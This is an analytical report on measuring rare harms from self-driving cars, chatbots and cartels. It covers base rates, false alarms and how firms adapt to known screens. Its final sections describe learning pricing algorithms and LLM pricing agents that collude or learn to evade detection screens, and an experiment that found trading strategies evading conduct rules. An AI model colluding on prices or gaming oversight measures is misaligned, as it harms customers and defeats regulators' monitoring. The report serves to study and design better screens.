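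Chance cannot plausibly explain the difference between the 58 serious crashes estimated for human drivers and Waymo's 3, so the main question is whether the human benchmark is right. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that Waymo calculates the comparison itself and that some safety advocates say its data are incomplete. But the benchmark would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. Even if human drivers would have had only 29 serious crashes, half of Waymo's estimate, 3 would still be about 90% fewer.

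Waymo's cars are newer than the average car and have better safety equipment, but their age explains very little of the difference in insurance claims between Waymo and human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes an analysis of claims over 25.3 million miles that included a comparison with the latest human-driven cars. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. For property damage, the figures were 88% and 86%.

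Human drivers also fail to report many minor crashes, whereas Waymo has to report its own, which makes Waymo look worse unless researchers correct for the difference. In an early study of 7.1 million miles, Kusano and colleagues (2024) found that Waymo had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers but only 55% fewer police-reported ones, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Injury and airbag crashes are probably the fairer comparison because people are more likely to report them.

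These results apply to Waymo, not to driverless cars in general. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers every company that files federal crash reports, but it compares types of crashes and does not estimate rates.

Crash rates leave out harm that happens without a crash. Recent entries in the AI Incident Database include reports of a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin and another that drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix. A city that wants to know how often self-driving cars block ambulances has to count those incidents separately.

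### How much exposure a rare harm requires

Deaths are much harder to assess than injuries because they are so rare. Suppose a company's cars have driven n miles without a fatal crash. If the true rate is r deaths per mile, the probability of having no deaths is about e^(−rn). Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = 3.00 and r = 3 / n

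This 95% upper bound is often called the rule of three. Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report. They used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are at least as safe, a company would have to drive them 3 / (1.09 / 100 million), or about 275 million, miles without a death. At the 2022 US rate of 1.34, it would need about 224 million miles.

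A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74. The death counts even if another driver caused the crash, as long as the human benchmark also includes deaths regardless of fault.

The test also has low power. A fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Even a fleet with a tenth of the human rate would fail about one time in four. Failing the test therefore does not show that a company's cars are dangerous, and a regulator that required companies to pass it would reject many safe fleets.

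Waymo's 271 million miles are close to the threshold, but its headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries and give no separate death rate. The national death rate also covers rural roads and highways, while Waymo's human benchmarks are for surface streets. A fair test would need a death rate for the same kinds of roads.

Software updates also make older miles weaker evidence about the cars now on the road. Waymo's total was just over 220 million miles at the end of March 2026, so its cars drove about 50 million miles in the next three months. At that pace, collecting 275 million miles on one version of the software would take well over a year.

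Measuring more common harms takes far less data. Waymo's benchmark implies about one serious crash per 4.7 million miles for human drivers, so 14 million miles without one would be enough. Regulators can therefore learn about serious injuries long before deaths. To use injury data to judge the risk of death, they have to assume that a system that prevents serious injuries also prevents deaths, which is plausible for cars but may not hold for every kind of AI.

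### Why chatbot harms are harder to count

Evidence about harm from chatbots has come largely from individual cases. Between May and July 2026, the AI Incident Database added 11 entries on chatbots and self-harm, violence or similar risks. They include allegations that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan a mass shooting at Florida State University, that it reinforced a man's delusions before a suicide attempt, and that Character.AI's chatbots exposed an 11-year-old to sexual and violent content. Many of the events happened more than a year before the database listed them.

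At least eight of the 11 entries involve ChatGPT, but it also has the most users, so this does not show that it is more dangerous than other chatbots. As with Tesla's crash reports, a comparison would require data on how much people use each chatbot, most of which the companies hold. In a rare disclosure in October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That would be 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it reported at the time. The estimate does not show whether ChatGPT makes these people safer or puts them in more danger.

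A small increase in harm would be hard to detect even with complete outcome data. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and, without it, 10 in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide each year, or 10,000 in total. If the chatbot increased the risk by 1%, it would cause 100 more deaths a year. The total could easily vary by that much by chance from year to year, so nobody could detect the increase from it. Some of the 10,000 would also have talked to the chatbot shortly before they died, even if it had no effect on them.

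Lawsuits can help with individual cases because they may reveal the conversations. A transcript in which a chatbot encourages someone to self-harm is strong evidence that something went wrong, whatever the overall rate. But families sue only if they find the conversations and suspect a connection, so the number of lawsuits is as unreliable a measure of how often harm occurs as the number of press reports.

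An absence of reports is also weak evidence that harm is rare. If a regulator could detect every harm, 30 million conversations without one would show that the rate was probably below one in 10 million. If only 32 in every 1,000 harms reached its records, as in the earlier example, it would need about 940 million conversations without a report to reach the same conclusion. In practice, the regulator could not do this calculation because it would not know how many conversations took place or what share of harms people report.

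## False alarms and the base rate of harm

Incident reports miss many harms, so a regulator may prefer to screen every market or product itself. But if the harm is rare, most of the flags will be false alarms, even when the screen is accurate.

### Why accurate screens raise so many false alarms

Suppose an authority screens 10,000 tenders and 1% of them are rigged. Its screen classifies 84% of both rigged and competitive tenders correctly, which is about what Huber and Imhof achieved in Switzerland. It flags 84 of the 100 rigged tenders, but also 16% of the 9,900 competitive ones, or 1,584. Only 84 of the 1,668 flagged tenders are rigged, so the predictive value is 5%.

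Statisticians call the share of harmful cases that a screen flags its sensitivity, and the share of harmless cases that it flags its false-positive rate. Bayes' rule combines them with the base rate:

predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

The top of the fraction is the share of all cases that are both harmful and flagged. The bottom adds the share that are harmless but flagged. In the example, this gives 0.0084 / (0.0084 + 0.1584), or 5%.

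The same screen would have a predictive value of 37% if 10% of tenders were rigged, and 84% if half of them were, as in Huber and Imhof's sample.

Huber and Imhof tested a stricter threshold, which had a false positive rate of about 10% and a false negative rate of about 30%. At a base rate of 1%, it would raise the predictive value only from 5% to just under 7%.

An authority may not know its screen's error rates either. *The value of screening tools in cartel cases* (Arve, Garcia Pires and colleagues, 2023) notes that doctors usually know how often a blood test is wrong, but nobody has comparable figures for most cartel screens. Cartels vary more than human bodies do, and there are too few known cases to measure the errors well.

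### Combining screens

One remedy is to run a second screen. The table shows how different combinations of screens would classify the same 10,000 tenders, assuming every screen is right 84% of the time.

| Rule for flagging a tender | Rigged tenders flagged (of 100) | Competitive tenders flagged (of 9,900) | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen flags it | 84 | 1,584 | 5% |
| Two independent screens both flag it | 71 | 253 | 22% |
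| Three independent screens all flag it | 59 | 41 | 59% |
| Either of two independent screens flags it | 97 | 2,915 | 3% |
| Two screens both flag it, but their errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 77 | 919 | 8% |

Requiring two flags removes most of the false positives but makes the authority miss 29 rigged tenders instead of 16. Accepting either flag catches more rigged tenders but produces more false positives.

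The improvement to 22% also depends on the screens making unrelated mistakes. Real screens rarely do, because many use the same data and similar economic ideas. The coefficient of variation and the relative distance, for example, both use the bids in a single tender, so a few honest firms with nearly identical costs could distort both. Honest bidders can also move together, as they did in the Ethereum auctions, which could trigger false alarms in any screen for coordination.

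Arve and colleagues simulated screens with correlations between 0.65 and 0.85 and found that adding screens still reduced false positives, with the second screen helping most. But the gain may be too small to matter. If the errors of two 84% screens had a correlation of 0.85, the predictive value would be less than 6%.

Similar screens can also give conflicting results. Austria's competition authority compared how much fuel prices varied in different EU countries. According to the OECD (2013), Finnish prices looked steady when the authority used the coefficient of variation and volatile when it used the variance of price changes.

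Screening cases that are already more likely to be harmful may be more effective. Raising the base rate from 1% to 10% increases the predictive value to 37%, a larger gain than a second independent screen provides. Arve and colleagues suggest that authorities rank markets by their risk of collusion and regularly screen the riskiest ones.

Complaints can also help authorities narrow down what to investigate. Brazil's competition authorities received so many complaints about fuel prices that they developed screens to decide which to pursue. But many of the complaints were about stations charging similar prices or changing them at the same time, so a screen for those patterns would add little new information.

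### What Korea's bid screen has found

Korea's competition authority, the Korea Fair Trade Commission, told the OECD that the bid-rigging screen it launched in 2006 flagged as many as 1,000 suspicious bids a year. By September 2015, the screen had uncovered three bid-rigging cases. If it flagged 1,000 bids every year, that is more than 3,000 flags per case.

The KFTC blamed several design flaws. The system scored every tender on the same four factors, even though bids to design and build something are higher for an innocent reason: companies spend heavily on their designs. It also analyzed each tender separately, so it could not show that the same firms kept winning. And it excluded small contracts. In 2015, only 4% of the contracts on the national procurement platform met its minimum size for goods and services.

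The system missed at least one known case, which involved apartment construction in Seongnam. It gave higher scores to tenders with fewer than ten bidders, and the Seongnam tender had more. The system was more useful when investigators added their own knowledge. While looking into high-scoring tenders for a Seoul subway extension, they noticed that the six winning companies had also won 27 of 33 earlier rail contracts. They searched the companies' offices and found incriminating documents.

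In January 2018, the KFTC finished redesigning its screening system to use separate criteria for different kinds of tender. For ordinary purchases, a winning bid of at least 99% of the expected price earns 40 points out of 100. If a tender's total exceeds 85, the system examines the past three years of tenders for the same product. The final score weights the tender at 70% and that history at 30%. An official then considers other information, such as links between the bidders, and decides which cases to investigate.

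The number of high-risk bids fell from 1,227 in 2017 to 297 in 2021. Between 2018 and 2021, the KFTC opened 26 investigations. Nine led to fines totaling 13.4 billion won, and four ended with warnings.

These figures measure different stages of the process. The 76% fall in high-risk bids shows that officials had less to review, but the new criteria could have produced the same fall by discarding real cartels along with the false positives.

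Half of the investigations led to a fine or a warning, and 35% led to a fine. This is a good success rate for the screen and the official together, but it doesn't measure the screen's predictive value alone, because the official had already set aside the less convincing flags.

The ratio of flags to investigations is the hardest to interpret. The KFTC opened six or seven investigations a year, while the system flagged 297 bids as high-risk in 2021. One investigation can cover many bids, but most flagged bids were probably never fully investigated, so nobody knows how many of them were rigged. None of these ratios measures how many cartels the system failed to flag.

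The more recent results are weaker. In the OECD's *Competition and Corruption in Public Procurement* (2026), the KFTC counts 10 cases over the past eight years in which the system led to fines. Nine had come by the end of 2021, so there seems to have been only one since, assuming the KFTC counted them the same way both times. In 2022, the KFTC uncovered bid rigging in the supply of manhole covers to the state electricity company and fined five firms 2.1 billion won.

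The system may have deterred some cartels, which would not show up in the number of cases. But the KFTC has also acknowledged that its criteria came from cases decided in the five years before 2018, and that the official in charge had other investigations to run. The KFTC scheduled a second upgrade for 2026.

### Eleven years of watching US gasoline prices

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began monitoring fuel prices in 2002. The FTC's *Activities in the Oil and Natural Gas Industries* (2010) describes a system covering retail prices in 360 cities and wholesale prices in 20 urban areas. Each week, the FTC used a statistical model to check whether prices were unusual compared with historical data. If staff could not find a market explanation for unusual prices, they consulted the government's energy statisticians and contacted state attorneys general, who could help decide whether to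 investigate.

By 2013, the monitoring had not uncovered any collusion. The OECD reported that every anomaly so far had an innocent explanation, such as a broken pipeline or a refinery fault.

Checking 360 cities for fuel cartels every week means 18,720 checks a year, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 19 false alarms a year. The US Justice Department had brought 23 criminal cases over local fuel cartels since 1970, or about one every two years. Even if the monitoring had caught cartels at that rate, there would have been about 35 false alarms for each cartel caught.

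The FTC's system may also have missed real cartels. The Justice Department brought the latest of those 23 cases in 2008, six years after the monitoring began, and the system evidently did not uncover it. A few colluding stations might barely change a city's average price, and a cartel in a small town could fall outside the 360 cities. In 11 years the system had found no cartels, though it did help the FTC explain price spikes quickly.

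### Nobody knows how common cartels are

The 1% base rate in the earlier example is only an assumption. Authorities know how many cartels they have caught, but to estimate the total, they also need to know what share they catch. If an authority uncovers 10 cartels a year, there could be 50 active cartels with a 20% chance of discovery each year, or 200 with a 5% chance.

Cartels that have been caught are a poor guide to that chance, because careless or quarrelsome cartels are probably easier to find and the best-run ones may never appear in the data.

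Working backward from the number of flags does not solve the problem either. Rearranging the earlier arithmetic gives:

base rate = (share of cases flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose the 84% screen flags 20% of tenders. The formula gives a base rate of 0.04 / 0.68, or 5.9%. But if the false-positive rate is 18% instead of 16%, the base rate is 3.0%, and at 20% it is zero. Few authorities could measure a false-positive rate that precisely.

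In *Cartels Uncovered*, Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen avoided part of the problem by studying cartels that had little reason to hide. Most cartels were legal in Finland until the early 1990s, and a government registry kept records of them from 1959. The researchers examined data from 1951 to 1990 on 193 manufacturing industries. The registry showed at least one nationwide cartel at some point in 134 of them (69%). They could not tell whether the rest had ever had one.

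The registry did not track cartels every year, so the researchers used a hidden Markov model. In this model, each industry either has a cartel or does not in any given year, but the records show which only some of the time. The researchers used it to estimate the chances that a cartel forms, that an existing one continues, and that the records show whether an industry has one.

In Finnish manufacturing, the estimated chance that an industry without a cartel would form one averaged 6% a year up to 1970 and 41% a year afterward. Existing cartels had an 88% chance of surviving each year, which implies an average life of about 8.5 years. Since industries formed cartels faster than they abandoned them, almost all of its industries had one by the end of the 1980s. Most of the cartels in the sample fixed prices. Industries more likely to have a cartel also had higher margins.

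This shows how common cartels can become without the threat of fines and prison sentences. That threat deters many firms today, so we can't conclude that nearly every industry has a cartel.

The Finnish result may be more relevant to tacit collusion between algorithms, which most countries do not prohibit. If cartels are rare because firms fear punishment, that fear will do much less to prevent sellers from using software that keeps prices high. The comparison is loose, because Finnish firms could meet and sign contracts, but it is a reason not to assume that algorithmic collusion is as rare as illegal cartels.

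### Estimating base rates for AI harms

There are few reliable base rates for harm from AI. The German fuel and US rental studies estimated how much pricing software raised margins or rents on average, but not the share of markets it harmed. The same average could come from small increases everywhere or large ones in a few places.

Simulations show how often algorithms collude, but only in markets and under instructions that the researchers choose, so a regulator cannot use the results to estimate how many real sellers' systems collude. Incident databases do not help much either, because they lack data on how widely AI systems are used.

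The base rate also depends on what counts as a case. Suppose five vendors supply pricing software to 15,000 fuel stations, and one vendor's product, used by 1,000 stations, is harmful. The base rate is 20% if the regulator screens vendors, but about 7% if it screens stations.

A regulator can estimate a base rate most directly with a random audit, thoroughly investigating randomly chosen cases whether or not a screen has flagged them. Suppose it audits 300 local markets where sellers use pricing software and finds harm in six. The estimated base rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 4%. Over that interval, the 84% screen would have a predictive value between 5% and 18%. This range is wide, but it would help the regulator decide how many investigators to hire.

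Auditing only flagged cases would cost less and would measure the predictive value directly, but it would not show how many harmful cases the screen misses. Finding those is expensive because they are rare among unflagged cases. In the example of 10,000 tenders, 8,332 have no flag and only 16 of those are rigged, or about one in 520. An authority that audited 200 of them at random would most likely find no rigged ones.

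Auditors also have to recognize the harm. For tacit algorithmic collusion, they would probably need to run test prices through each seller's software. If they recognize only half of the harmful cases, the true base rate is twice the estimate.

The Finnish registry is a partial precedent. By 1966, it had sent 17,543 inquiries to firms and trade associations, and Hyytinen and colleagues cite a historian's judgment that it worked "in a fairly random manner". Their model relies on this, because if the registry had contacted only suspicious industries, its records would have been a much worse guide to other industries.

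A regulator today might need a new legal power to audit markets at random. Under EU law, the European Commission must have reasonable grounds to suspect an infringement before it orders a surprise inspection, and random selection doesn't provide them. The rule protects companies from arbitrary searches, so a legislature that wanted random audits would have to decide how intrusive they could be.

### Harms too small to notice

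Some harms have a tiny effect on each person but matter because they affect so many people. These harms are likely to produce false negatives.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. After eight weeks, the covert chatbot had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

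A regulator without access to the chatbot might look for such an effect by polling its users before and after. If opinion is evenly split, the number of people needed in each poll is:

n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (change in opinion)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power. Each poll needs about 39,200 people to detect a change of 0.01, but only about 90 to detect a change of 0.21. Two ordinary polls of 1,000 people each would have only about a 7% chance of detecting the 0.01 change, hardly more than the 5% chance of a false positive.

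More detailed questions would make the effect easier to detect. On the scale that Kalla used to measure attitudes, the covert chatbot's effect was 0.034 standard deviations, which would take about 13,600 people per poll to detect. But if the regulator sampled from all voters and only a tenth of them used the chatbot, the average change on the evenly split question would shrink to a tenth of a percentage point, and detecting it would take 3.9 million people per poll.

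Even a poll that large could not identify the cause. News and election campaigns also change opinions, sometimes by more than a point, and a bigger sample does not separate their effects from the chatbot's. Kalla could separate them because participants were randomly assigned to groups.

Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI systems now persuade people better than expert humans do in studies, yet there is no sign of this in the real world. If chatbots were shifting the opinions of large numbers of users by 20 percentage points, somebody would probably have noticed. The lack of evidence is a much weaker reason to rule out a one-point shift, which could still mean 100,000 changed minds among 10 million users.

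Combining data from many markets can reveal small effects that no single market would show. Suppose pricing software adds 3 cents to a fuel station's margin, but margins differ by about 10 cents between stations for other reasons. The increase would be undetectable at one station, but across 100 stations the uncertainty in the average falls to 1 cent, which is small enough to detect it. A regulator would then know that the software was raising margins on average, but not at which stations.

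### Choosing a threshold

The best threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. Let C be the cost of investigating an innocent firm and L the loss from failing to investigate a harmful one. If the probability of harm is p, an investigation is worthwhile when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, or:

p > C / (C + L)

If a needless investigation costs $1 million and a missed cartel costs $19 million, an authority should investigate whenever the probability of a cartel is above 5%. At a base rate of 1%, a market flagged by the 84% screen has a probability just above that threshold. So a screen whose alarms are false about 19 times out of 20 can still be worth using if the harm is costly enough and the authority has enough staff.

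The stricter threshold from Huber and Imhof's study would miss 14 more of the 100 rigged tenders but avoid 594 false alarms. It is therefore better only if missing a rigged tender does less than about 42 times as much harm as a false alarm (594 / 14).

Arve and colleagues consider false positives a more serious problem than missed cartels. They argue that pursuing an innocent firm takes resources away from finding a real cartel, while a cartel missed today may be caught later. This argument is persuasive for a small agency that can run only a few investigations a year. But customers keep paying inflated prices until the cartel ends, and Hyytinen and colleagues cite estimates suggesting that cartels convicted in the US lasted five to seven years on average.

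The amount of evidence an authority needs should also depend on how intrusive its response is. Arve and colleagues argue that flags from two screens should be enough to justify a surprise inspection in the EU. If the base rate is 10% and two independent screens are each 84% accurate, about 75% of the firms flagged by both would be guilty, which seems a reasonable basis for a search. At a base rate of 1%, nearly four in five of the firms searched would be innocent. An authority could respond to weaker flags less intrusively, such as by requesting cost data.

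This reasoning is more questionable for rare catastrophes. Suppose that missing a dangerous AI system would cause $10 billion in damage and an investigation still costs $1 million. The regulator should then investigate even if the probability of danger is only 0.01%, under the formula.

But if just one system in 100,000 is dangerous, the 84% screen will produce about 19,000 false alarms for each dangerous system it finds, and well under 0.01% of its flags will be correct. Investigating them all would cost about $19 billion per dangerous system found, more than the damage it would prevent. The regulator would need a cheap way to eliminate most of the flags. An initial check costing $10,000 per flag would cut the cost of the false alarms to about $190 million per dangerous system found.

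The regulator also probably could not measure the base rate. An audit of 300 random systems would almost certainly find no dangerous ones, even if they were 10 times as common. The regulator could not rely on catching a missed case later, as a cartel authority might, because the first clear sign in the outcome data could be the catastrophe. It would have to screen for earlier warning signs, such as near misses, without knowing how often they lead to disaster.

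## How firms and algorithms adapt to a known screen

The error rates used so far depend on firms behaving the same way whether or not an authority is screening them. But a cartel that knows which pattern triggers a flag may be able to change the pattern and keep the high price.

### What hiding costs a cartel

Firms lose almost nothing by changing some patterns. Cover bids are a good example, because nobody intends them to win. Between 2013 and 2018, UK demolition firms rigged bids for 19 contracts worth over £150 million in total. According to the CMA's *Rigged bids, real costs* (2026), one firm sent its pricing document to a rival with instructions to bid 8% to 10% more, and told another rival to bid 10% to 12% more. If the firms had been worried about a screen for bunched losing bids, they could have chosen margins further apart without changing the price the client paid.

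Harrington points out that a cartel can also easily beat the test of whether firms' bids are unrelated after accounting for costs. It can work out what each member would have bid under competition and raise each of those bids by 20%, which leaves them as unrelated as before.

Cartels do not always take such precautions. The economists Bajari and Ye ran this test and a related one on 138 road maintenance contracts in Minnesota and the Dakotas. The tests flagged two pairs of firms, with one firm in both. All three firms had faced penalties or paid damages over bid rigging in the late 1980s. This suggests that the tests can work even though a careful cartel could beat them, but it doesn't prove that the firms were colluding again.

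Other patterns are expensive to hide. The Ohio dairies that charged less for longer deliveries could have removed that anomaly by lowering their bids in the nearby districts where they colluded, but they would have earned less on each contract. They could instead have raised their bids in the distant districts where they competed, but they would have lost contracts.

Harrington and Imhof argue more generally that a strategic cartel can weaken most screens but not defeat them. Cartels that sell to other manufacturers often raise prices gradually, probably to avoid making buyers suspicious, but the delay costs them money. A cartel that phases in a $10 increase evenly over a year collects only about half as much extra in that year as one that raises the price at once. To minimize its chance of detection, a cartel would have to leave the price alone, and then it would have no purpose.

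This argument is most convincing for screens based on the price buyers pay, since the profit comes from that price, and much weaker for statistics based on losing bids. Harrington therefore recommends that authorities choose screens that are costly to beat, as well as easy to automate and based on readily available data.

### How a screen can hold a cartel together

A badly chosen screen can also make collusion easier. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a simple model. Suppose two firms with no costs bid repeatedly for contracts, and the buyer will pay at most $100,000 for each contract. If both firms always bid $100,000 and each wins half the time, each earns an average of $50,000 per tender. Either firm could bid slightly less and earn almost $100,000 once, but the two would then compete and the price would fall to zero.

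If each firm values a dollar from the next tender at 40 cents today, colluding forever is worth $50,000 / (1 − 0.4), or about $83,000. Undercutting is worth more than that, so the cartel cannot last.

Now suppose an authority screens for structural breaks by flagging any sudden change in the winning bid, and both firms expect a penalty if a flag is raised. If they have colluded since monitoring began, the steady price of $100,000 never triggers a flag. But if one firm undercuts the other, the price war that follows will. Neither firm can prevent the flag alone, because the lowest bid sets the price. If the expected penalty is worth more than $50,000 to each firm at that point, undercutting no longer pays, so the screen helps the cartel deter cheating.

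Harrington and another economist, Cyrenne, had already found a similar danger in models where authorities investigate large, rapid price changes. The danger is probably smaller if investigators can identify the firm that broke up the cartel and treat it leniently, because the threat of investigation deters that firm only if it expects to suffer too.

### Tests that competitive firms can always pass

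Ortner and colleagues propose using safe tests, which competitive firms pass with probability approaching one as data accumulate, in every environment the regulator considers possible. The environment includes the firms' costs, what they know about each other, and the cost of preparing a bid. A firm is competitive if each of its bids maximizes its expected profit from that tender, given how the others bid. Such a firm must be able to pass even if all its rivals are colluding.

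A firm that bids competitively will almost certainly pass a safe test, so honest firms have very little to fear from it. A member that leaves the cartel and bids competitively will almost certainly pass too, so the others cannot threaten to use the authority to punish it. A test for sudden price changes is not safe, because a price war between other firms can make an honest firm fail.

One safe test counts how often a firm narrowly loses. It relies on the cost of preparing a bid, which one study put at 2.2% to 3.9% of the engineer's cost estimate for highway contracts in California. Suppose preparing a bid costs at least $2,000, and the maximum price is $100,000. A competitive firm bids only if it expects to earn back the $2,000. If it often lost by less than $100, it could win many more profitable contracts by bidding $100 less. Ortner and colleagues prove that a competitive firm cannot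 expect to lose by less than $100 in more than 100 / 2,000, or 5%, of tenders.

An honest firm could exceed 5% by bad luck, so the authority might flag only firms that narrowly lose more than 25% of the time. Over M tenders, the chance of flagging a competitive firm is then at most:

e^(−(0.25 − 0.05)² × M / 2)

This limit is 37% after 50 tenders, 5% after 150 and 0.2% after 300. The true rate is probably lower, but the guarantee is weak without a lot of data. The guarantee also depends on the regulator's assumption about costs. If some firms can prepare a bid for $300, they could honestly lose by less than $100 in up to a third of tenders, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

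The test can still hurt a cartel. In a simple version of the model, the most profitable arrangement is for both firms to bid the maximum price every time, which the test would flag. To pass, they have to leave a gap between their bids in some tenders, and since neither can bid above the maximum, the winner has to bid below it. This makes collusion less profitable, so each firm has less to lose by cheating, and a cartel that was barely stable without the test will collapse.

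With the numbers above, however, few cartels would be that fragile. The two firms could pass the test by leaving a $100 gap in half of their tenders, at an average cost of $50 per contract. The proof shows that a safe test can make some collusion impossible, but not that it usually will. This test is cheap to beat, so it does not meet Harrington's standard.

Cartels that survive a safe test will usually pass it. Any member can avoid a flag by bidding competitively, so if the penalty is large, no firm will stay in a cartel that is likely to get it flagged. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a firm is competing, although a flag is still strong evidence against it. An authority that gets no flags cannot tell whether the test has broken up the cartels or the cartels have learned to pass it.

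Authorities can safely flag any firm that fails either of two safe tests. They can also safely run an ordinary screen and then flag only the firms that fail a safe test as well. This second approach is useful because many ordinary screens are not safe. Ortner and colleagues doubt that the coefficient of variation and the relative distance are safe, because both assess whole tenders and could implicate an honest firm that bid against a cartel.

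### The missing bids in Tsuchiura

Ortner and colleagues looked for signs of adaptation in about 400 public auctions held by the Japanese city of Tsuchiura between May 2007 and October 2009. The median auction had five bidders and a winning bid of about $98,000. Two of the researchers had previously found evidence of collusion there.

A cartel that wanted to avoid a variance screen, which flags bids that are unusually close together, would keep its bids apart. In Tsuchiura, firms almost never won or lost by a tiny margin, and winning bids very close to the maximum price were also rare.

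The absence of close losing bids is suspicious. Suppose a firm wins 100 contracts at $98,000 each, and the next-lowest bid is always at least $2,000 higher. The firm could have raised every bid by 1% and still won all 100 contracts, earning another $98,000. It cannot see rivals' bids in advance, so one large gap means little. But a firm that bids regularly should notice that it could charge more. If it never raises its bids, it is not maximizing its profit, and a likely reason is that it has agreed to leave the gap.

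The researchers turned this into a second safe test. If a competitive firm raised all its bids by 1%, it should lose at least about 1% of its contracts. Otherwise the increase would be profitable, and the firm would already have made it. This test requires no assumptions about the cost of preparing a bid. A regret audit uses similar reasoning, measuring how much more a seller would have earned by systematically replacing its chosen prices with others.

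Using both tests makes it harder for a cartel to avoid detection. If it spreads its bids out to avoid close losses, it risks failing the test for missing bids. To pass both tests, it would have to produce some close bids, but not too many.

The Tsuchiura data are better evidence of collusion than of adaptation. Ortner and colleagues call their evidence of adaptation suggestive and cite Kawai and colleagues' alternative explanation that a mediator helped the cartel coordinate its bids. The gaps could also be a precaution to ensure that the chosen firm wins. Cartels in Switzerland left gaps that were large relative to the spread of their losing bids. About half of the rigged tenders in that sample came from Ticino, where the cartel collapsed three years before the Swiss authority began developing its screen.

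In other Japanese data, missing bids were more common in auctions with high winning bids. In industries that the authorities investigated, they were also more common before the investigation than after it. Both findings point to collusion, but neither shows why the cartels kept their bids apart. To find out, researchers would need to know whether the gaps appeared only after authorities began looking for close bids.

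There is other evidence that companies respond to what regulators measure. Ortner and colleagues cite two studies that found clusters of mergers just below the size that would attract more scrutiny.

### When a learning system does the adapting

To evade a screen, a human cartel has to know or guess what the authority is looking for, while a system that learns from its profits only needs to be penalized. The table illustrates how this could happen, using invented profits for three pricing patterns in a market where costs vary.

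| Pricing pattern | Profit before penalties | Profit after a penalty of 5 for steady prices | Profit after a penalty of 1.5 times the extra profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High and steady | 30 | 25 | 18 |
| High and varying | 29 | 29 | 18.5 |
| Competitive, following costs | 22 | 22 | 22 |

Without penalties, a pricing algorithm would learn to charge a high, steady price. If the authority penalizes steady prices, the algorithm will do best by varying its price, and customers will still pay too much. This can happen even if the algorithm's owner doesn't know about the screen or want to evade it. A penalty based on the extra profit from overcharging makes the competitive price the best choice.

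Real penalties may arrive too slowly for software to learn from them directly. In St. Gallen, sanctions came three years after the Swiss investigation began. But a developer might honestly try to keep its customers out of trouble by penalizing suspicious patterns during training. Sellers might also abandon software that attracts investigations. Either process could favor software that only looks competitive over software that actually competes.

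Some misleading patterns arise without a penalty. The Q-learning sellers in Ye's simulation faced no screen, but some of them learned to charge less when demand was high. Ye warns that this could make coordination much harder to detect.

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) is the closest experiment to deliberate evasion. It used automated search in a simulated market and found trading strategies that evaded fixed conduct rules. A trained detector caught all 2,400 cases tested but also flagged 15% of a large legitimate trader's sessions. Because the researchers set up the search to find such strategies, the experiment does not show that an ordinary trading system would arrive at them by accident. When they asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to do the same job, it refused in all 240 rounds.

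The study also shows how a control can make alerts uninformative. Language models with legitimate trading tasks triggered alerts only when they accidentally traded with themselves. Once the researchers blocked such trades, alerts fell to zero. This drop was bound to happen, so it was not evidence that the models' other conduct was acceptable.

Penalties seem to work better when they are based on the harm. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, put copies of the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 in the two-seller market that Fish and colleagues used. With the profit-focused prompt, average prices were above the competitive benchmark in 76% of runs. A warning in the prompt reduced prices but did not eliminate the overcharge relative to that benchmark. Expected damages based on the overcharge brought prices close to the benchmark.

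Garra based these damages on an earlier model by Harrington, in which damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price that an established cartel eventually charges, but a fixed fine does not. A fixed fine is the same for small and large overcharges, so it gives the cartel no reason to choose a small one.

Garra's result is encouraging, but the sellers were not very collusive to begin with. Only about 5% of the runs with the profit-focused prompt had prices above the monopoly level. An authority would also have to estimate the competitive price, and a learning system could exploit any error in the estimate just as it might exploit a flaw in a variance screen.

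Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used penalties too, and published the rules in advance. Severe collusion still fell sharply. They measured collusion by how far firms specialized in different products and how concentrated the markets became. The penalties also depended on public market outcomes, so the models may have merely learned to avoid the measured patterns. Checking whether buyers paid less would help rule this out.

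Direct evidence of accidental evasion still seems lacking. A simple experiment would be to train identical sellers with and without a penalty for a particular statistic, then compare what buyers paid. If the statistic improved but prices stayed high, the sellers would have learned to evade the screen.

### Publishing a screen or keeping it secret

The UK has tried both approaches. The CMA drew criticism for publishing the 2017 tool for public buyers. Publishing it was risky because a cartel that obtained a copy could run its planned bids through the tool and adjust them until they passed.

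The CMA has since withdrawn the tool, according to its page for *Screening for cartels* (2017), which gives no reason. It now uses an in-house system, the Bid Rigging Intelligence Tool. Pilots with government departments have begun to produce enforcement leads. In its 2026 paper, the CMA recommends publishing how much procurement the screening covers and how many leads and investigations result, but not methods or evaluation data that could help firms evade detection.

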